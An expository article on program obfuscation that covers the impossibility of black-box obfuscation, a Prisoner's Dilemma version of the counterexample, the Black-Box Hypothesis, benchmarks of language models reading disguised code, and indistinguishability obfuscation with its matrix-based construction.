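The fix is to make the reader's requests unpredictable. She adds a random string to each one, and D uses it to produce a fresh random encryption. D first passes the string through a keyed function, because a simulator that controlled the randomness directly could use it to break the encryption. Her request at each gate is then random except for the two encrypted bits and the type of gate. These have 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 combinations, so each answer is wrong with probability at most 64ε. If ε is one in a billion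 and the circuit has a million gates, the chance that any answer is wrong is at most 6.4%. The theorem therefore also holds for approximate obfuscators, if one-way functions exist.

Barak and colleagues left open whether an obfuscator could succeed if the obfuscated program only had to agree with the original on most inputs drawn from some fixed distribution. Nir Bitansky and Omer Paneth later showed that this is also impossible for some programs, under a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions.

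Another weaker goal is to obfuscate only simple programs, such as threshold circuits of constant depth. These circuits have a fixed number of layers however long the input is, and their gates can test whether enough of their inputs are 1. Barak and colleagues showed that if factoring certain large numbers is hard, some of these circuits can't be obfuscated either. The counterexample is about as complex as the keyed functions used in encryption, so a class of programs simple enough to exclude it would also exclude much of what cryptographers want to protect.

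### Programs that may still be hidden

No single method can hide every program, but the theorem does not rule out hiding particular useful programs. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived, and they suggest that restricting what programs do may be more fruitful than restricting how complex they are.

The two programs in the counterexample show how narrow it is. Program C releases a message when given the right password, and Canetti and Dakdouk showed how to hide such programs under their assumption. The original D runs its input on *a* and compares the result with *b*. Wichs and Zirdelis can hide compute-and-compare programs like this if *b* is random. So under these assumptions an obfuscator can protect either program from a reader who has only that one, but no obfuscator can protect both from a reader who has the two together.

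Using one program to help read another also threatens code that is much more ordinary, as in the earlier example of locked boxes used as side information. For side information fixed in advance, Bitansky and colleagues replace the box with a helper program. The helper takes a circuit, runs it on a fixed list of inputs, and uses a secret key to compute a string from all the results. Someone who has an obfuscated encryption program can give it to the helper, but someone with only black-box access to the encryption program has no circuit small enough to give. Indistinguishability obfuscation protects the helper's own key.

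This matters for the VBB definition even if no reader ever has such a helper. The definition requires that a simulator exist for every reader, but not that there be a way to find it. Bitansky and colleagues consider a stronger requirement, that one universal simulator work for every reader when given that reader's code. They prove that an obfuscator meets it exactly when it is also secure against side information. If the obfuscation that protects the helper exists, a large class of ordinary cryptographic programs can't be hidden in this stronger sense. In 2014 they wrote that cryptographers still did not understand well which programs can be VBB obfuscated.

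The circuit proof also depends on the reader's ability to take a circuit apart into gates. Barak and colleagues imagine a device that everyone can use, which stores a circuit under a random label and runs it for anyone who presents the label and an input. If such devices exist for circuits of every size, efficient circuit obfuscators exist too. An obfuscated circuit is then little more than a label and a call to the device, and D is too small to make that call on encrypted bits. If the device has a fixed size and programs can be larger than it, the impossibility result holds again.

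### A Prisoner's Dilemma program that cannot be hidden

Barak and colleagues' program D has the same form as a program in a program game, since its output depends on what the program it receives does. The example below therefore rebuilds their counterexample out of moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The example is not theirs, and they do not discuss games.

Suppose that programs may contain loops, and that a program which runs forever counts as defecting, a convention that *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows. Call the new program HandshakeBot. It contains two random 128-bit strings, *a* and *b*. A program in this game can output only a move, so it has to give away *b* one bit at a time. For each number *i* from 1 to 128, let *tᵢ* be a very short program that always defects and carries *a* and *i* in a comment. HandshakeBot follows two rules:

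1. If the opponent's program is *tᵢ* for some *i*, cooperate if the *i*-th bit of *b* is 1 and defect if it is 0.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program on each of *t*₁ to *t*₁₂₈, with a limit on the number of steps. Cooperate if its 128 moves spell *b*, counting cooperation as 1 and defection as 0. Defect if they don't.

The first rule corresponds to program C and the second to program D. When two copies of HandshakeBot meet, each runs the other on the 128 short programs, gets the right moves and cooperates. Obfuscated copies cooperate too if the step limit is high enough, because the second rule depends only on how the opponent's program behaves. CliqueBot, which compares texts, would defect against any rewritten version of itself.

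MuteBot is the same program with its first rule changed so that it always defects against *tᵢ*. When two copies of MuteBot play each other, each runs the other on the short programs, gets 128 defections and defects, unless *b* is all zeros.

A reader can tell the two apart by running the program she holds on its own text, since HandshakeBot will cooperate and MuteBot will defect. No obfuscation can prevent this without changing how the program behaves. Someone with only black-box access can't run this test because she doesn't have the text. She can only try programs of her own, and to get anything but a defection she has to guess *a* or write a program whose moves spell *b*. With 2⁶⁰ attempts she succeeds with probability at most 1/2⁶⁷, less than 1 in 10²⁰, so to her both programs look as though they always defect.

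Both players benefit from what the program's text reveals. An opponent with only black-box access to HandshakeBot would conclude that it never cooperates and would defect, so both players would get 0. An opponent with even an obfuscated copy can discover that the program cooperates with copies of itself and submit that copy as her own program, which gives both players 2.

She can do even better by writing a program that contains her copy of HandshakeBot, passes any very short input to it, and defects against everything else. HandshakeBot runs this program on *t*₁ to *t*₁₂₈, gets the right moves and cooperates. Her program receives the text of HandshakeBot, which is much longer than any *tᵢ*, and defects. She gets 3 and the other player gets −1, although she has never learned *a* or *b*. Two copies of HandshakeBot are therefore not a program equilibrium. The moves that spell *b* prove that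 a program contains the secret or a working copy of a program that does, but they don't prove that it will cooperate.

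## Whether reading a program tells more than running it

Barak and colleagues designed their counterexamples so that the text would reveal a secret. Most programs aren't designed this way, and computer scientists have long suspected that people can do little with the text of an ordinary program except run it. The oldest support for this suspicion is a theorem Henry Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral thesis.

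### Rice's theorem

By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for all programs with loops. A property of behaviour is one that two programs with the same behaviour always share, such as cooperating with every opponent. Having fewer than 100 lines is not a property of behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not.

No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it ever cooperates. Given any program M, one can write a new program that ignores its opponent, runs M, and cooperates once M finishes. The new program cooperates exactly when M halts, so an algorithm that could always detect cooperation could also tell whether M halts. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

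The same trick works for any other non-trivial property. If programs that run forever lack the property, she takes some program P that has it and writes a program that runs M and then behaves like P. If programs that run forever have the property, she does the same with a P that lacks it.

Rice's theorem does not apply to circuits, because they always finish. Trying every input answers any question about a circuit's behaviour, so what matters is how long the answer takes. Efficient algorithms can decide some non-trivial properties of circuits. For example, as Bernd Borchert and Frank Stephan observed, it is easy to check whether a circuit outputs 0 when all its input bits are 0.

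### The Black-Box Hypothesis

Barak and colleagues replied that a single run is enough for that check, so the text isn't needed. They conjectured that if an efficient randomised algorithm can decide a property of a circuit's behaviour from its text, another can decide it with black-box access and an upper bound on the circuit's size. Other researchers now call this the Black-Box Hypothesis. Each algorithm must be right with probability at least two thirds on every circuit, and repeating it can make errors as rare as needed.

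The size bound can make a difference, as Barak and colleagues show with an example. Suppose a program with loops always halts and takes inputs numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Suppose also that it either outputs 0 on every input or outputs 1 on some input whose number is smaller than the length of the shortest program with the same behaviour. Someone who has the program's text can find out which by trying every input up to the text's length. Someone who can only run the program, and doesn't know its length, can't know how many inputs to try.

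Barak and colleagues also considered a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which the reader only has to be right about circuits from some chosen collection. This version covers more questions, and it is false if one-way functions exist. In one counterexample, the collection is the circuits that behave like one of the unobfuscatable programs, and the question is whether the program's hidden string *c* begins with 1. Anyone with a working copy can reconstruct the program and read *c*, while someone with only black-box access can hardly do better than guess.

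This doesn't refute the original hypothesis, because the reader in that hypothesis must be right about every circuit. She could ask whether a circuit behaves exactly like an unobfuscatable program whose *c* begins with 1. But after reconstructing such a program, she would still have to check that it agrees with her circuit on every input, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently.

### Does this program ever defect?

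Suppose a circuit reads a 128-bit fingerprint of its opponent's code and outputs 1 to defect or 0 to cooperate. Its owner promises that it never defects. The circuit might always cooperate, or it might defect on a single fingerprint chosen at random. Recognising that fingerprint takes only about 250 gates, and the owner can pad the circuit that always cooperates with idle gates until both versions are the same size.

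Someone with black-box access gets the same answers from both circuits until she tries the right string, as with a password checker. She needs at least 2¹²⁸/3 attempts, or about 10³⁸, to be right about both circuits with probability two thirds. A machine making a billion billion attempts per second would take more than three trillion years. Even a quantum computer would need on the order of 2⁶⁴ attempts.

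With the program's text, the question becomes whether any input makes a given circuit output 1, a problem called circuit satisfiability. It can be easy for a particular circuit, for instance if the programmer wrote the fingerprint into the code. But if the circuit stores only the result of a complicated function, like the password lock described earlier, there may be no faster way to find out whether any input produces that result than trying every input.

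Circuit satisfiability is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check, and P would equal NP. Most researchers expect that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it.

The Black-Box Hypothesis implies that P differs from NP. If P equalled NP, a reader could decide efficiently from a circuit's text whether it ever defects. This is a property of the circuit's behaviour, so under the hypothesis someone with only black-box access could also decide it efficiently. But deciding it that way takes at least 2ⁿ/3 runs on *n*-bit inputs, which is not efficient.

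*Oracles Are Subtle But Not Malicious* points out that no exchange of messages of reasonable length with a helper could convince someone with only black-box access that a function is always zero. Someone with the program's text can at least check a formal proof if there is one, and DUPOC relies on such proofs.

### What a refutation would take

Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues argue in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (2017) that the hypothesis would also be hard to refute. They conjecture that it is false exactly when circuit satisfiability has a fairly efficient algorithm, and have proved this for several kinds of property.

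Their method is easiest to follow for the question of whether a program defects on an odd number of inputs. Someone with black-box access has to try nearly all the inputs, because a single defection can change the answer. Now suppose that a reader could answer the question efficiently from the text. She could then decide whether any circuit C ever outputs 1:

1. Make *n* modified copies of C. Each copy outputs 1 only on inputs that make C output 1 and that also pass some random tests. The tests get stricter from copy to copy, so the copies keep roughly a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on of those inputs.
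2. Ask of each copy whether it outputs 1 on an odd number of inputs. If the answer is yes for any copy, C outputs 1 somewhere.

If C never outputs 1, neither do its copies, and the answer is always no. If C outputs 1 on some input, then by a lemma of Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani, some copy outputs 1 on exactly one input with probability at least one half. Twenty repetitions reduce the chance of wrongly answering no to less than one in a million.

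Impagliazzo and colleagues extend this to other properties. They start from a simple circuit for which changing the output on any one of a great many inputs changes whether it has the property. The reader shifts the inputs of a modified copy of C at random, then flips the simple circuit's output wherever the copy outputs 1. If this changes her verdict on whether the circuit has the property, C must output 1 somewhere.

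Such a starting circuit always exists if the property depends only on how many inputs a program defects on. The verdict must change between *k* − 1 and *k* defections for some *k*, so a circuit that defects on either the first *k* − 1 or the first *k* inputs will work. If a reader can efficiently decide any non-trivial property of this kind, then circuits of polynomial size can solve circuit satisfiability. The result is about circuits because the reader needs a suitable starting circuit for each input length, and there may be no general procedure for finding one.

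The same is true of properties that only functions with small circuits have. One such property is behaving exactly like an unobfuscatable program whose hidden string begins with 1, so using those programs to refute the original hypothesis, as attempted above, would require solving satisfiability. But Impagliazzo and colleagues can't rule out a counterexample for which no simple circuit has a fragile verdict.

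### Weaker readers and the present status

In *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, Chapman and Williams (2021) ask the same question about other kinds of code and reader. They prove the hypothesis for some readers much weaker than a general efficient algorithm, such as polynomial-size circuits with a fixed number of layers, whose gates can each combine any number of bits. No reader of this kind can decide any non-trivial property of general circuits.

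The proof uses the fact that these shallow circuits can't compute whether a long string *y* has an odd number of 1s. Suppose that one of them, the reader, could decide a property that some circuit C has and a circuit that always cooperates lacks. For any *y*, we can write a new circuit that defects on an input exactly when C does and *y* has an odd number of 1s. If the number is odd, the new circuit behaves like C, and otherwise it always cooperates. Deciding whether the new circuit has the property would therefore determine whether the number is odd. Writing out the new circuit takes almost no computation, since only the bits of *y* vary, so the reader would have computed something that shallow circuits can't.

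Here the reader fails because the program is more powerful and can do a calculation that the reader cannot. Chapman and Williams find this counterintuitive, since one might expect a more powerful program to give a reader more to learn from. They also consider nondeterministic circuits, which output 1 if some choice of extra "guess" bits leads to 1. For readers of polynomial size, the hypothesis about these circuits is equivalent to the claim that small circuits can't solve every problem in NP.

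In 2021, Chapman and Williams called the original hypothesis a major open problem, and nobody appears to have proved or refuted it since. Impagliazzo and colleagues had asked whether indistinguishability obfuscation could help settle it.

### Programs simple enough to read

For some restricted kinds of program, reading the program provably reveals more than running it. Impagliazzo and colleagues give the example of read-once branching programs. Such a program is a diagram of decision points, each reading one input bit and leading along one of two arrows, and no route reads the same bit twice. Small decision trees are a special case, as are finite automata on inputs of fixed length, which read their input once from left to right and store only their current state, one of a fixed list.

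A reader can find out whether a finite automaton ever defects on a 128-bit input by following all inputs at once:

1. Mark the starting state.
2. For each of the 128 positions, mark every state that the automaton can reach from a currently marked state by reading either a 0 or a 1, and erase the old marks.
3. After the last position, see whether any marked state is one in which the automaton defects.

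An automaton that defects on one secret 128-bit string needs 130 states. It uses 129 to count how many bits have matched so far, from 0 to 128, and one to record a mismatch. A reader can work out which states the automaton could be in after each bit by looking up at most 128 × 130 × 2 = 33,280 transitions. If she records how she reached each state, she can trace the route back and read off the secret string. Someone who can only run the automaton would need about 10³⁸ attempts to find it.

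The method works because the automaton never returns to a bit, so every route through the diagram corresponds to a real input. A program that can look at the same bit twice may have a route that requires the bit to be 0 at one point and 1 at another. The diagram may then show a route to defection that no input can follow, so the reader has to work out which routes are possible, which is again a satisfiability problem.

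Some programs are so simple that you can work out what they compute without reading their source code. A monotone read-once formula combines its inputs with AND and OR, uses each input once and never negates anything. Dana Angluin and her colleagues showed that an algorithm can reconstruct any such formula with *n* inputs from a number of queries that grows with *n*², so the Black-Box Hypothesis holds for these formulas. A single query, with every input set to 1, shows whether a formula ever outputs 1.

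### Reading code disguised by ordinary methods

Software companies and malware authors mostly disguise their code with methods that have no proof of security. They replace meaningful variable names, add instructions that have no effect, or swap simple operations for longer equivalents. In control-flow flattening, they cut a program into blocks and put them all in one loop, where a number that changes on every pass determines which block runs next. The program behaves the same, but its text no longer shows the order in which the blocks run.

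Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, tested how well small language models follow such code. They gave seven openly available models 20 functions in Python or JavaScript, each under 15 lines, and asked for the exact output on a given input. They compared the results with those of 50 computer science undergraduates who did the same tasks in an earlier study. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models and for the students.

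| | Original | Names removed | Misleading names | Flattened | Names removed and flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 | 16.8 | 19.8 |
| Students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 34.2 | 31.1 |

Removing names made little difference to the two stronger models, but misleading names lowered both models' scores by more than 10 points. Flattening also lowered their scores, and accuracy tended to be lower when the flattened code had more states to track. Each model's figure combines 500 runs under 21 prompts, some of which limited the answer to 50 tokens or added distracting code, so the models might do better with more favourable prompts.

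*Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) also reports consistently lower accuracy on disguised Java programs. But larger models cope better. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (2026), GPT-4.1 solved 90.0% of its tasks on disguised code at the first attempt and Qwen3-Coder-30B solved 90.5%, both close to their rates on plain code. Six of the seven models did worse when they first tried to restore the code to a readable form and then worked from the result.

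Predicting a program's output reveals no more than running the program would. Recovering readable code is more relevant to the Black-Box Hypothesis, because it might show how a program behaves on inputs that nobody has tried. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (2026) tests models on this task with 2,108,736 obfuscated programs, made from 2,092 C and C++ programs by combining six kinds of obfuscation. The models received pseudocode decompiled from machine code and had to rewrite it clearly while preserving its meaning.

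At the heaviest level of obfuscation, DeepSeek-R1 scored 62.89% for preserving meaning, against 58.30% for ChatDEOB, a model trained specifically for deobfuscation. These scores measure similarity to the original program, and a similar program can still behave differently on the inputs that matter. The general-purpose models tested, which included GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

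Models also have more trouble deobfuscating longer programs. *JsDeObsBench* (2025) measures how often the code that models recover from obfuscated JavaScript runs correctly. When program length rose from 100–200 characters to 900–1,000, the rate fell by about 34 percentage points for Mixtral, a general-purpose model, and by about 5 for Codestral, which specialises in code. Conventional deobfuscation tools were more stable as length increased.

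Engineers who attack disguised hardware combine reading with running. Some chip designers add secret key bits to a circuit so that it works properly only with the right key. Ahmed and Shamsi study an attacker who has the circuit's design but not the key, and who can query a working chip. In the usual attack, a satisfiability solver looks for an input on which two possible keys would give different outputs. The attacker tries that input on the chip, discards every key that gives an output different from the chip's, and repeats until all the remaining keys make the circuit behave identically. No known algorithm solves satisfiability quickly for every circuit, but solvers are often fast enough on the circuits that engineers build.

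## Indistinguishability obfuscation and what it hides

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator achieves VBB for every program, and alongside that proof they proposed a weaker goal that it does not rule out, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). VBB compares someone who reads a program with someone who can only run it, whereas iO compares two programs that behave identically. After an obfuscator rewrites one of them, no efficient reader should be able to tell which one it started from.

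### Two programs for one function

*How to Use Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (Sahai and Waters, 2013) gives the example of *a*(*b* + *c*) and *ab* + *ac*. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are single bits. Multiplying two bits takes an AND gate, and adding them without carrying takes an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The first formula needs two gates and the second needs three, so a programmer can add an idle gate to the first. Both circuits now have three gates and give the same output on all eight inputs, but anyone who looks at the gates can see which formula the programmer used. An indistinguishability obfuscator has to hide which one it was.

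Formally, such an obfuscator O must preserve the program's behaviour and enlarge it by at most a polynomial factor, as a VBB obfuscator must. In addition, for every efficient reader A there has to be a negligible function α such that, for any two circuits C₁ and C₂ that compute the same function and have the same size *k*,

|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ α(*k*).

If someone tosses a coin to choose which circuit to obfuscate, the reader can correctly guess which one was chosen with probability at most ½ + α(*k*)/2. The definition doesn't involve a simulator or black-box access.

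The bound depends on circuit size, so it gives no useful guarantee for circuits with only three gates. A programmer can fix this by adding many idle gates first. In the version Block teaches, the obfuscator instead takes a separate number that sets the security level, much like the length of a key.

### Why the impossibility proof does not apply

The impossibility proof compares a program that returns *b* on the secret input *a* with one that always returns zeros. VBB obfuscation would have to hide this difference, whereas iO only has to make two programs look alike if they give the same output on every input. HandshakeBot and MuteBot give different outputs on some inputs, so iO doesn't have to hide which one a player has submitted.

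Barak and colleagues also built programs whose original source code anyone can reconstruct from any working copy. An obfuscator can satisfy the iO definition perfectly and still let a reader recover the source code of such a program F. If C₁ and C₂ both behave like F, a reader reconstructs the same F from either obfuscated text, so the reconstruction doesn't help her tell whether the obfuscator started from C₁ or C₂.

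### An obfuscator that takes too long

Barak and colleagues prove that indistinguishability obfuscators exist if running time doesn't matter. Their obfuscator takes a circuit C, goes through all circuits of the same size in alphabetical order, and outputs the first one that computes the same function as C. If two circuits have the same size and behaviour, the output is identical for both, so even a reader with unlimited time can't tell which one was obfuscated.

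This is practical for the two three-gate circuits above. There are fewer than 15 million ways to write a circuit with three inputs and three gates, and checking each one takes eight runs. With 128 inputs and 100 gates, there are more than 2¹⁸⁰⁰ circuits, and checking a single one on every input takes 2¹²⁸ runs.

An indistinguishability obfuscator can make a secret easier to read. Goldwasser and Rothblum pointed out in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (2007) that it publishes a small circuit with the same behaviour, which sometimes reveals a great deal. For example, an obfuscator could output the smallest equivalent circuit. A password lock that stores only the result of a one-way function might need thousands of gates to compute that function. The smallest circuit with the same behaviour just compares the input with the password, which takes 127 gates for a 128-bit password, and anyone can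 read the password from those gates. This obfuscator still meets the iO definition, because it turns every lock for that password into the same circuit.

### Why iO needs a further assumption

If P equalled NP, an obfuscator could efficiently find the alphabetically first circuit equivalent to C. Checking whether two circuits are equivalent would be easy, because a single input on which they disagree proves that they differ. The obfuscator could then also decide efficiently whether any circuit equivalent to C has a description that starts with 0. That would settle the first bit of the description, and it could settle the remaining bits in order the same way.

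But in that case one-way functions would not exist, because an algorithm could find an input for any given output in the same bit-by-bit way. So the existence of efficient iO doesn't imply that one-way functions exist, whereas the existence of efficient VBB obfuscation would. Without one-way functions, a password lock protects nothing even after iO, because any reader can work out an input that opens it.

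In *One-Way Functions and (Im)perfect Obfuscation* (2014), Komargodski, Moran and colleagues prove that efficient iO gives one-way functions if, for some problem in NP, every efficient randomised algorithm fails at all but finitely many input lengths. This assumption is somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, but it only requires the problem to have some hard cases, whereas a one-way function has to be hard to invert on random inputs.

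The argument is short if the obfuscated program always behaves exactly like the original. Let Z be a circuit that always outputs 0. The candidate one-way function takes the obfuscator's random choices as input and returns the text that O produces from Z with those choices. If an efficient algorithm could invert this function, it could also be used to find out whether a circuit C, of the same size as Z, ever outputs 1:

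1. Obfuscate C.
2. Ask the inverter for random choices that turn Z into the resulting text, and check its answer.
3. Repeat many times. If the inverter ever succeeds, C never outputs 1. If it always fails, C almost certainly outputs 1 on some input.

If C never outputs 1, it behaves like Z, so an efficient inverter can't distinguish their obfuscated versions and succeeds about as often with C as with Z. If C outputs 1 on some input, so does its obfuscated version. No random choices can turn Z into such a program, so the inverter always fails. An efficient inverter would therefore decide circuit satisfiability, which is NP-complete, and this would contradict the assumption.

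The argument is harder to make if the obfuscator occasionally makes mistakes, because an unlucky random choice might turn Z into a program that sometimes outputs 1, and the inverter might find that choice. Because such choices are rare, Komargodski and colleagues obfuscate the circuits twice and estimate how many random choices lead to a given text, instead of looking for just one.

### As good as any other obfuscator

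The iO definition requires the obfuscations of two programs with the same size and behaviour to look alike, but it is not obvious how much that hides. Goldwasser and Rothblum therefore defined best-possible obfuscation, which allows an obfuscated program to reveal only what every other program of the same size and behaviour also reveals. Formally, for every efficient reader L, there must be an efficient simulator S such that, for any two circuits C₁ and C₂ of the same size and behaviour, no efficient algorithm can tell L(O(C₁)) from S(C₂), where O is the obfuscator. Unlike the VBB simulator, S is given the text of a program. It can therefore handle a reader that just outputs the obfuscated program, although the same reader defeats the most demanding version of VBB.

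Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that, for efficient obfuscators, this definition is equivalent to iO. Suppose O is an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator. The simulator obfuscates C₂ and runs L on the result. If someone could tell L(O(C₁)) from L(O(C₂)), they could also tell O(C₁) from O(C₂) by running L first, which iO rules out.

For the other direction, suppose a reader outputs the obfuscated program she is given. Her simulator, given a circuit C₂ with the same size and behaviour as C₁, must produce something that looks like O(C₁). Since C₂ also has the same size and behaviour as itself, the simulator's output must look like O(C₂) too. So O(C₁) and O(C₂) must look alike.

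C₂ can be any program with the same size and behaviour as C₁, including the most opaque one anyone could write. A reader can extract nothing from the obfuscated text of C₁ that she couldn't also extract from C₂ itself.

The first half of the proof requires O to be efficient because the simulator has to run it. The obfuscator that outputs the smallest circuit is too slow for this. When it is given a well-written lock, its output reveals the password, which an efficient simulator can't work out from the lock's text.

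A better obfuscator might have to make programs much larger. The lecture notes *Program Obfuscation II* cover this case with a hypothetical future obfuscator O′ that hides more than O. Suppose O′ turns 1,000-gate programs into million-gate programs. A programmer who has only O can add idle gates to her program C until it has a million gates, and then obfuscate it with O.

Suppose an efficient reader can work out a secret from O's output. O′(C) also has a million gates and behaves like C. Anyone who has O′(C) can apply O to it, and by the iO property the reader's method must work about equally well on the new output. So O′ didn't hide the secret either. Barak and colleagues prove a similar result about readers who try to tell two programs apart.

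Existing obfuscators for special programs therefore show some of what iO can hide. If Wee's assumption is true, a programmer can write a password into her code in plain text, add idle gates until the code is as large as Wee's version, and apply iO. The result hides the password as well as Wee's obfuscator does. She needs to know the size of Wee's version but doesn't have to produce it.

An obfuscator may give the best possible protection and still hide nothing. Goldwasser and Rothblum show this with ordered decision diagrams, which read their input bits in a fixed order and never return to one, much like the finite automata in the previous section. Every function has a unique smallest diagram of this kind, and an efficient algorithm can find it from any other, so an obfuscator that publishes the smallest diagram reveals no more than any other diagram for the same function. But every such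 diagram for a password checker gives the password away. An obfuscator that outputs general circuits may do better, as Wee's does under his assumption.

Goldwasser and Rothblum also gave evidence that efficient iO protects a program only from readers with limited computing time. Suppose an efficient obfuscator made the texts of any two equivalent formulas exactly equally likely. For any formula that is never true, there would then be random choices that turn it and a known never-true formula of the same length into the same text. These choices would be a short, checkable proof that the formula is never true, because a formula that is sometimes true could not produce that text. Most researchers do not expect every never-true formula to have a short proof, so such an obfuscator probably does not exist.

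### Hiding a key in published code

The best-possible theorem doesn't establish whether any program can hide a particular secret. Waters and Sahai found a way to prove that a secret can be hidden, for programs designed with iO in mind. The programmer designs the program so that removing the critical part wouldn't change what it does. A reader of the obfuscated code then can't tell whether that part is there.

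For example, they turn secret-key encryption into public-key encryption, as Diffie and Hellman hoped to do by scrambling an encryption program. Barak and colleagues had shown that this fails for some encryption schemes, so the choice of scheme matters.

The simplest candidate extends the encryption of single bits from the circuit proof to whole messages. With a keyed function F and a key K, the sender encrypts *m* as a random string *r* together with F_K(*r*) ⊕ *m*, where ⊕ flips the bits of *m* wherever F_K(*r*) has a 1. One could publish an obfuscated program that does this for any *m* and *r*. But an eavesdropper who sees *r* could run the program on *r* and a message of all zeros to get F_K(*r*), and then use it to read the real message. No obfuscation can prevent this, because she only has to run the program.

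Waters and Sahai add a generator G that stretches *n* random bits into 2*n* bits that look random. Their program computes *y* = G(*r*) and returns *y* and F_K(*y*) ⊕ *m*. The receiver, who knows K, computes F_K(*y*) and removes the mask. An eavesdropper sees *y*, but she would need *r* to make the program use *y* again, and she can't easily find *r* because G is hard to invert.

The key K is still in the published program, so she might try to extract it. The proof that she can't do this uses a punctured key, which computes F_K on every input except one chosen string *y*\*. To anyone who has only the punctured key, F_K(*y*\*) looks random.

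Functions with such keys can be built as a tree. A generator turns K into two new keys, turns each of those into two more, and so on, with one level for each bit of the input. The input's bits determine which branch to follow, and the value at the end is the output of F. The punctured key contains, for each level, the key on the branch that the path to *y*\* does not take. For 256-bit inputs, it consists of 256 keys, which together lead to every endpoint except that of *y*\*.

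Suppose the eavesdropper has the obfuscated program and one encrypted message, consisting of *y*\* = G(*r*\*) and F_K(*y*\*) ⊕ *m*\*. The proof changes what she sees in four steps, and she can't notice any of them:

1. Replace the program with one that contains the punctured key and the single value F_K(*y*\*), which it uses whenever *y* = *y*\*. It behaves exactly as before, so she can't tell the two apart after iO, provided that both have been padded to the same size.
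2. Replace *y*\* with 2*n* truly random bits. The string *r*\* isn't used anywhere else, so noticing the change would mean distinguishing G's output from random bits.
3. Delete F_K(*y*\*) from the program and make it return an error if *y* = *y*\*. G has at most 2ⁿ outputs among 2²ⁿ possible strings, so with probability at least 1 − 1/2ⁿ no *r* gives *y*\*, and the program never reaches the deleted line. Its behaviour is therefore the same, and iO applies again.
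4. Replace F_K(*y*\*) in the encrypted message with random bits. She now has only the punctured key, so she can't tell the difference.

After the fourth step, the mask on *m*\* consists of random bits that appear nowhere else, so the eavesdropper can learn nothing about *m*\* from the encrypted message. If she could learn anything about *m*\* from the published program, she could detect at least one of the changes. The modified programs exist only in the proof.

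The proof uses iO in the first and third steps, each time on two programs that behave identically. The other steps depend on G and F, which can be built from any one-way function, so iO and Komargodski and colleagues' assumption are enough for the whole scheme. The proof shows that the message stays hidden, so the eavesdropper can't extract all of K from the code, since she could use it to decrypt the message. The proof doesn't rule out that the code reveals part of K, such as its first bit.

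### What a player who publishes iO code can rely on

Suppose a seller's bargaining program accepts an offer if it is at least her cost of 50 plus a margin of 12. A program with a cost of 40 and a margin of 22 would accept exactly the same offers and could be the same size. If the seller applies iO before giving her program to a buyer, he can't tell from the code which of the two he has. He can still find the lowest price it accepts, 62, with at most seven offers, because iO doesn't hide which offers the program accepts. iO hides how the program decides as well as any program of the same size and behaviour could.

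The seller can often check whether iO protects a secret by asking whether a program of the same size and behaviour could omit it. Her cost passes this test, since the code the buyer sees would look the same if her cost were 40. The lowest price she accepts doesn't, because every equivalent program must reject offers below 62.

A password also fails the test, since every equivalent program accepts that password and no other. iO still hides the password if some equivalent program of the same size hides it, but nobody has proved without assumptions that such a program exists. The definition of iO alone also doesn't guarantee hiding that a program defects on one secret input, because a program without that exception behaves differently.

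Barak and colleagues describe a similar problem for Alice, who has found a faster way to factor large numbers. She wants to sell Bob a program that uses her method to break RSA, a widely used encryption system, without revealing the method. If another program of the same size breaks RSA with the same outputs and doesn't reveal how to factor, Alice's obfuscated program doesn't reveal it either. If Bob could extract a factoring method from every such program, he could extract one from hers. Alice can't determine from the iO guarantee which is true, so she would have to find out before selling the program.

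## How indistinguishability obfuscation is built, and at what cost

Barak and colleagues defined iO in 2001. In 2013, Sanjam Garg and five other cryptographers published the first candidate construction of efficient iO for general programs.

### A program as a chain of matrices

The 2013 candidate uses a theorem by David Barrington from the 1980s, which shows how to evaluate a shallow circuit by multiplying 5 × 5 matrices. The user chooses each matrix according to one bit of her input. To compute *x* AND *y*, Barrington takes two matrices A and B for which AB and BA differ, and the user multiplies four matrices in this order:

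1. A if *x* is 1
2. B if *y* is 1
3. A⁻¹, the inverse of A, if *x* is 1
4. B⁻¹, the inverse of B, if *y* is 1

Wherever the bit is 0, she uses the identity matrix, which changes nothing. If either bit is 0, the remaining matrices cancel and the product is the identity. If both bits are 1, the product is ABA⁻¹B⁻¹, which differs from the identity. Barrington found matrices for which this result can serve as A or B in another AND, so he could nest the construction. Each extra layer of gates makes the chain up to four times as long. Ten layers can take about a million matrices, and a hundred layers can take more than 10⁶⁰.

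A program in this form is a list of matrix pairs, with one matrix for 0 and one for 1 at each step. Garg and colleagues insert a random matrix and its inverse between neighbouring steps and multiply each into both matrices in the pair beside it. These random matrices cancel when the user multiplies the chain. Someone who saw only one matrix from each pair would learn nothing except the product, but a reader of the program has both. In the example, she could set *y* to 1 and treat *x* as 1 at the first step and 0 at the third, which gives ABB⁻¹ = A.

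Garg and colleagues therefore hide every matrix entry in an encoding, a form of encryption that lets anyone add hidden numbers, multiply them a fixed number of times, and then test whether the result is zero. The encodings allow only products that take one matrix from each step, in order. Random scaling factors spoil the result if the user gives the same input bit different values at different steps.

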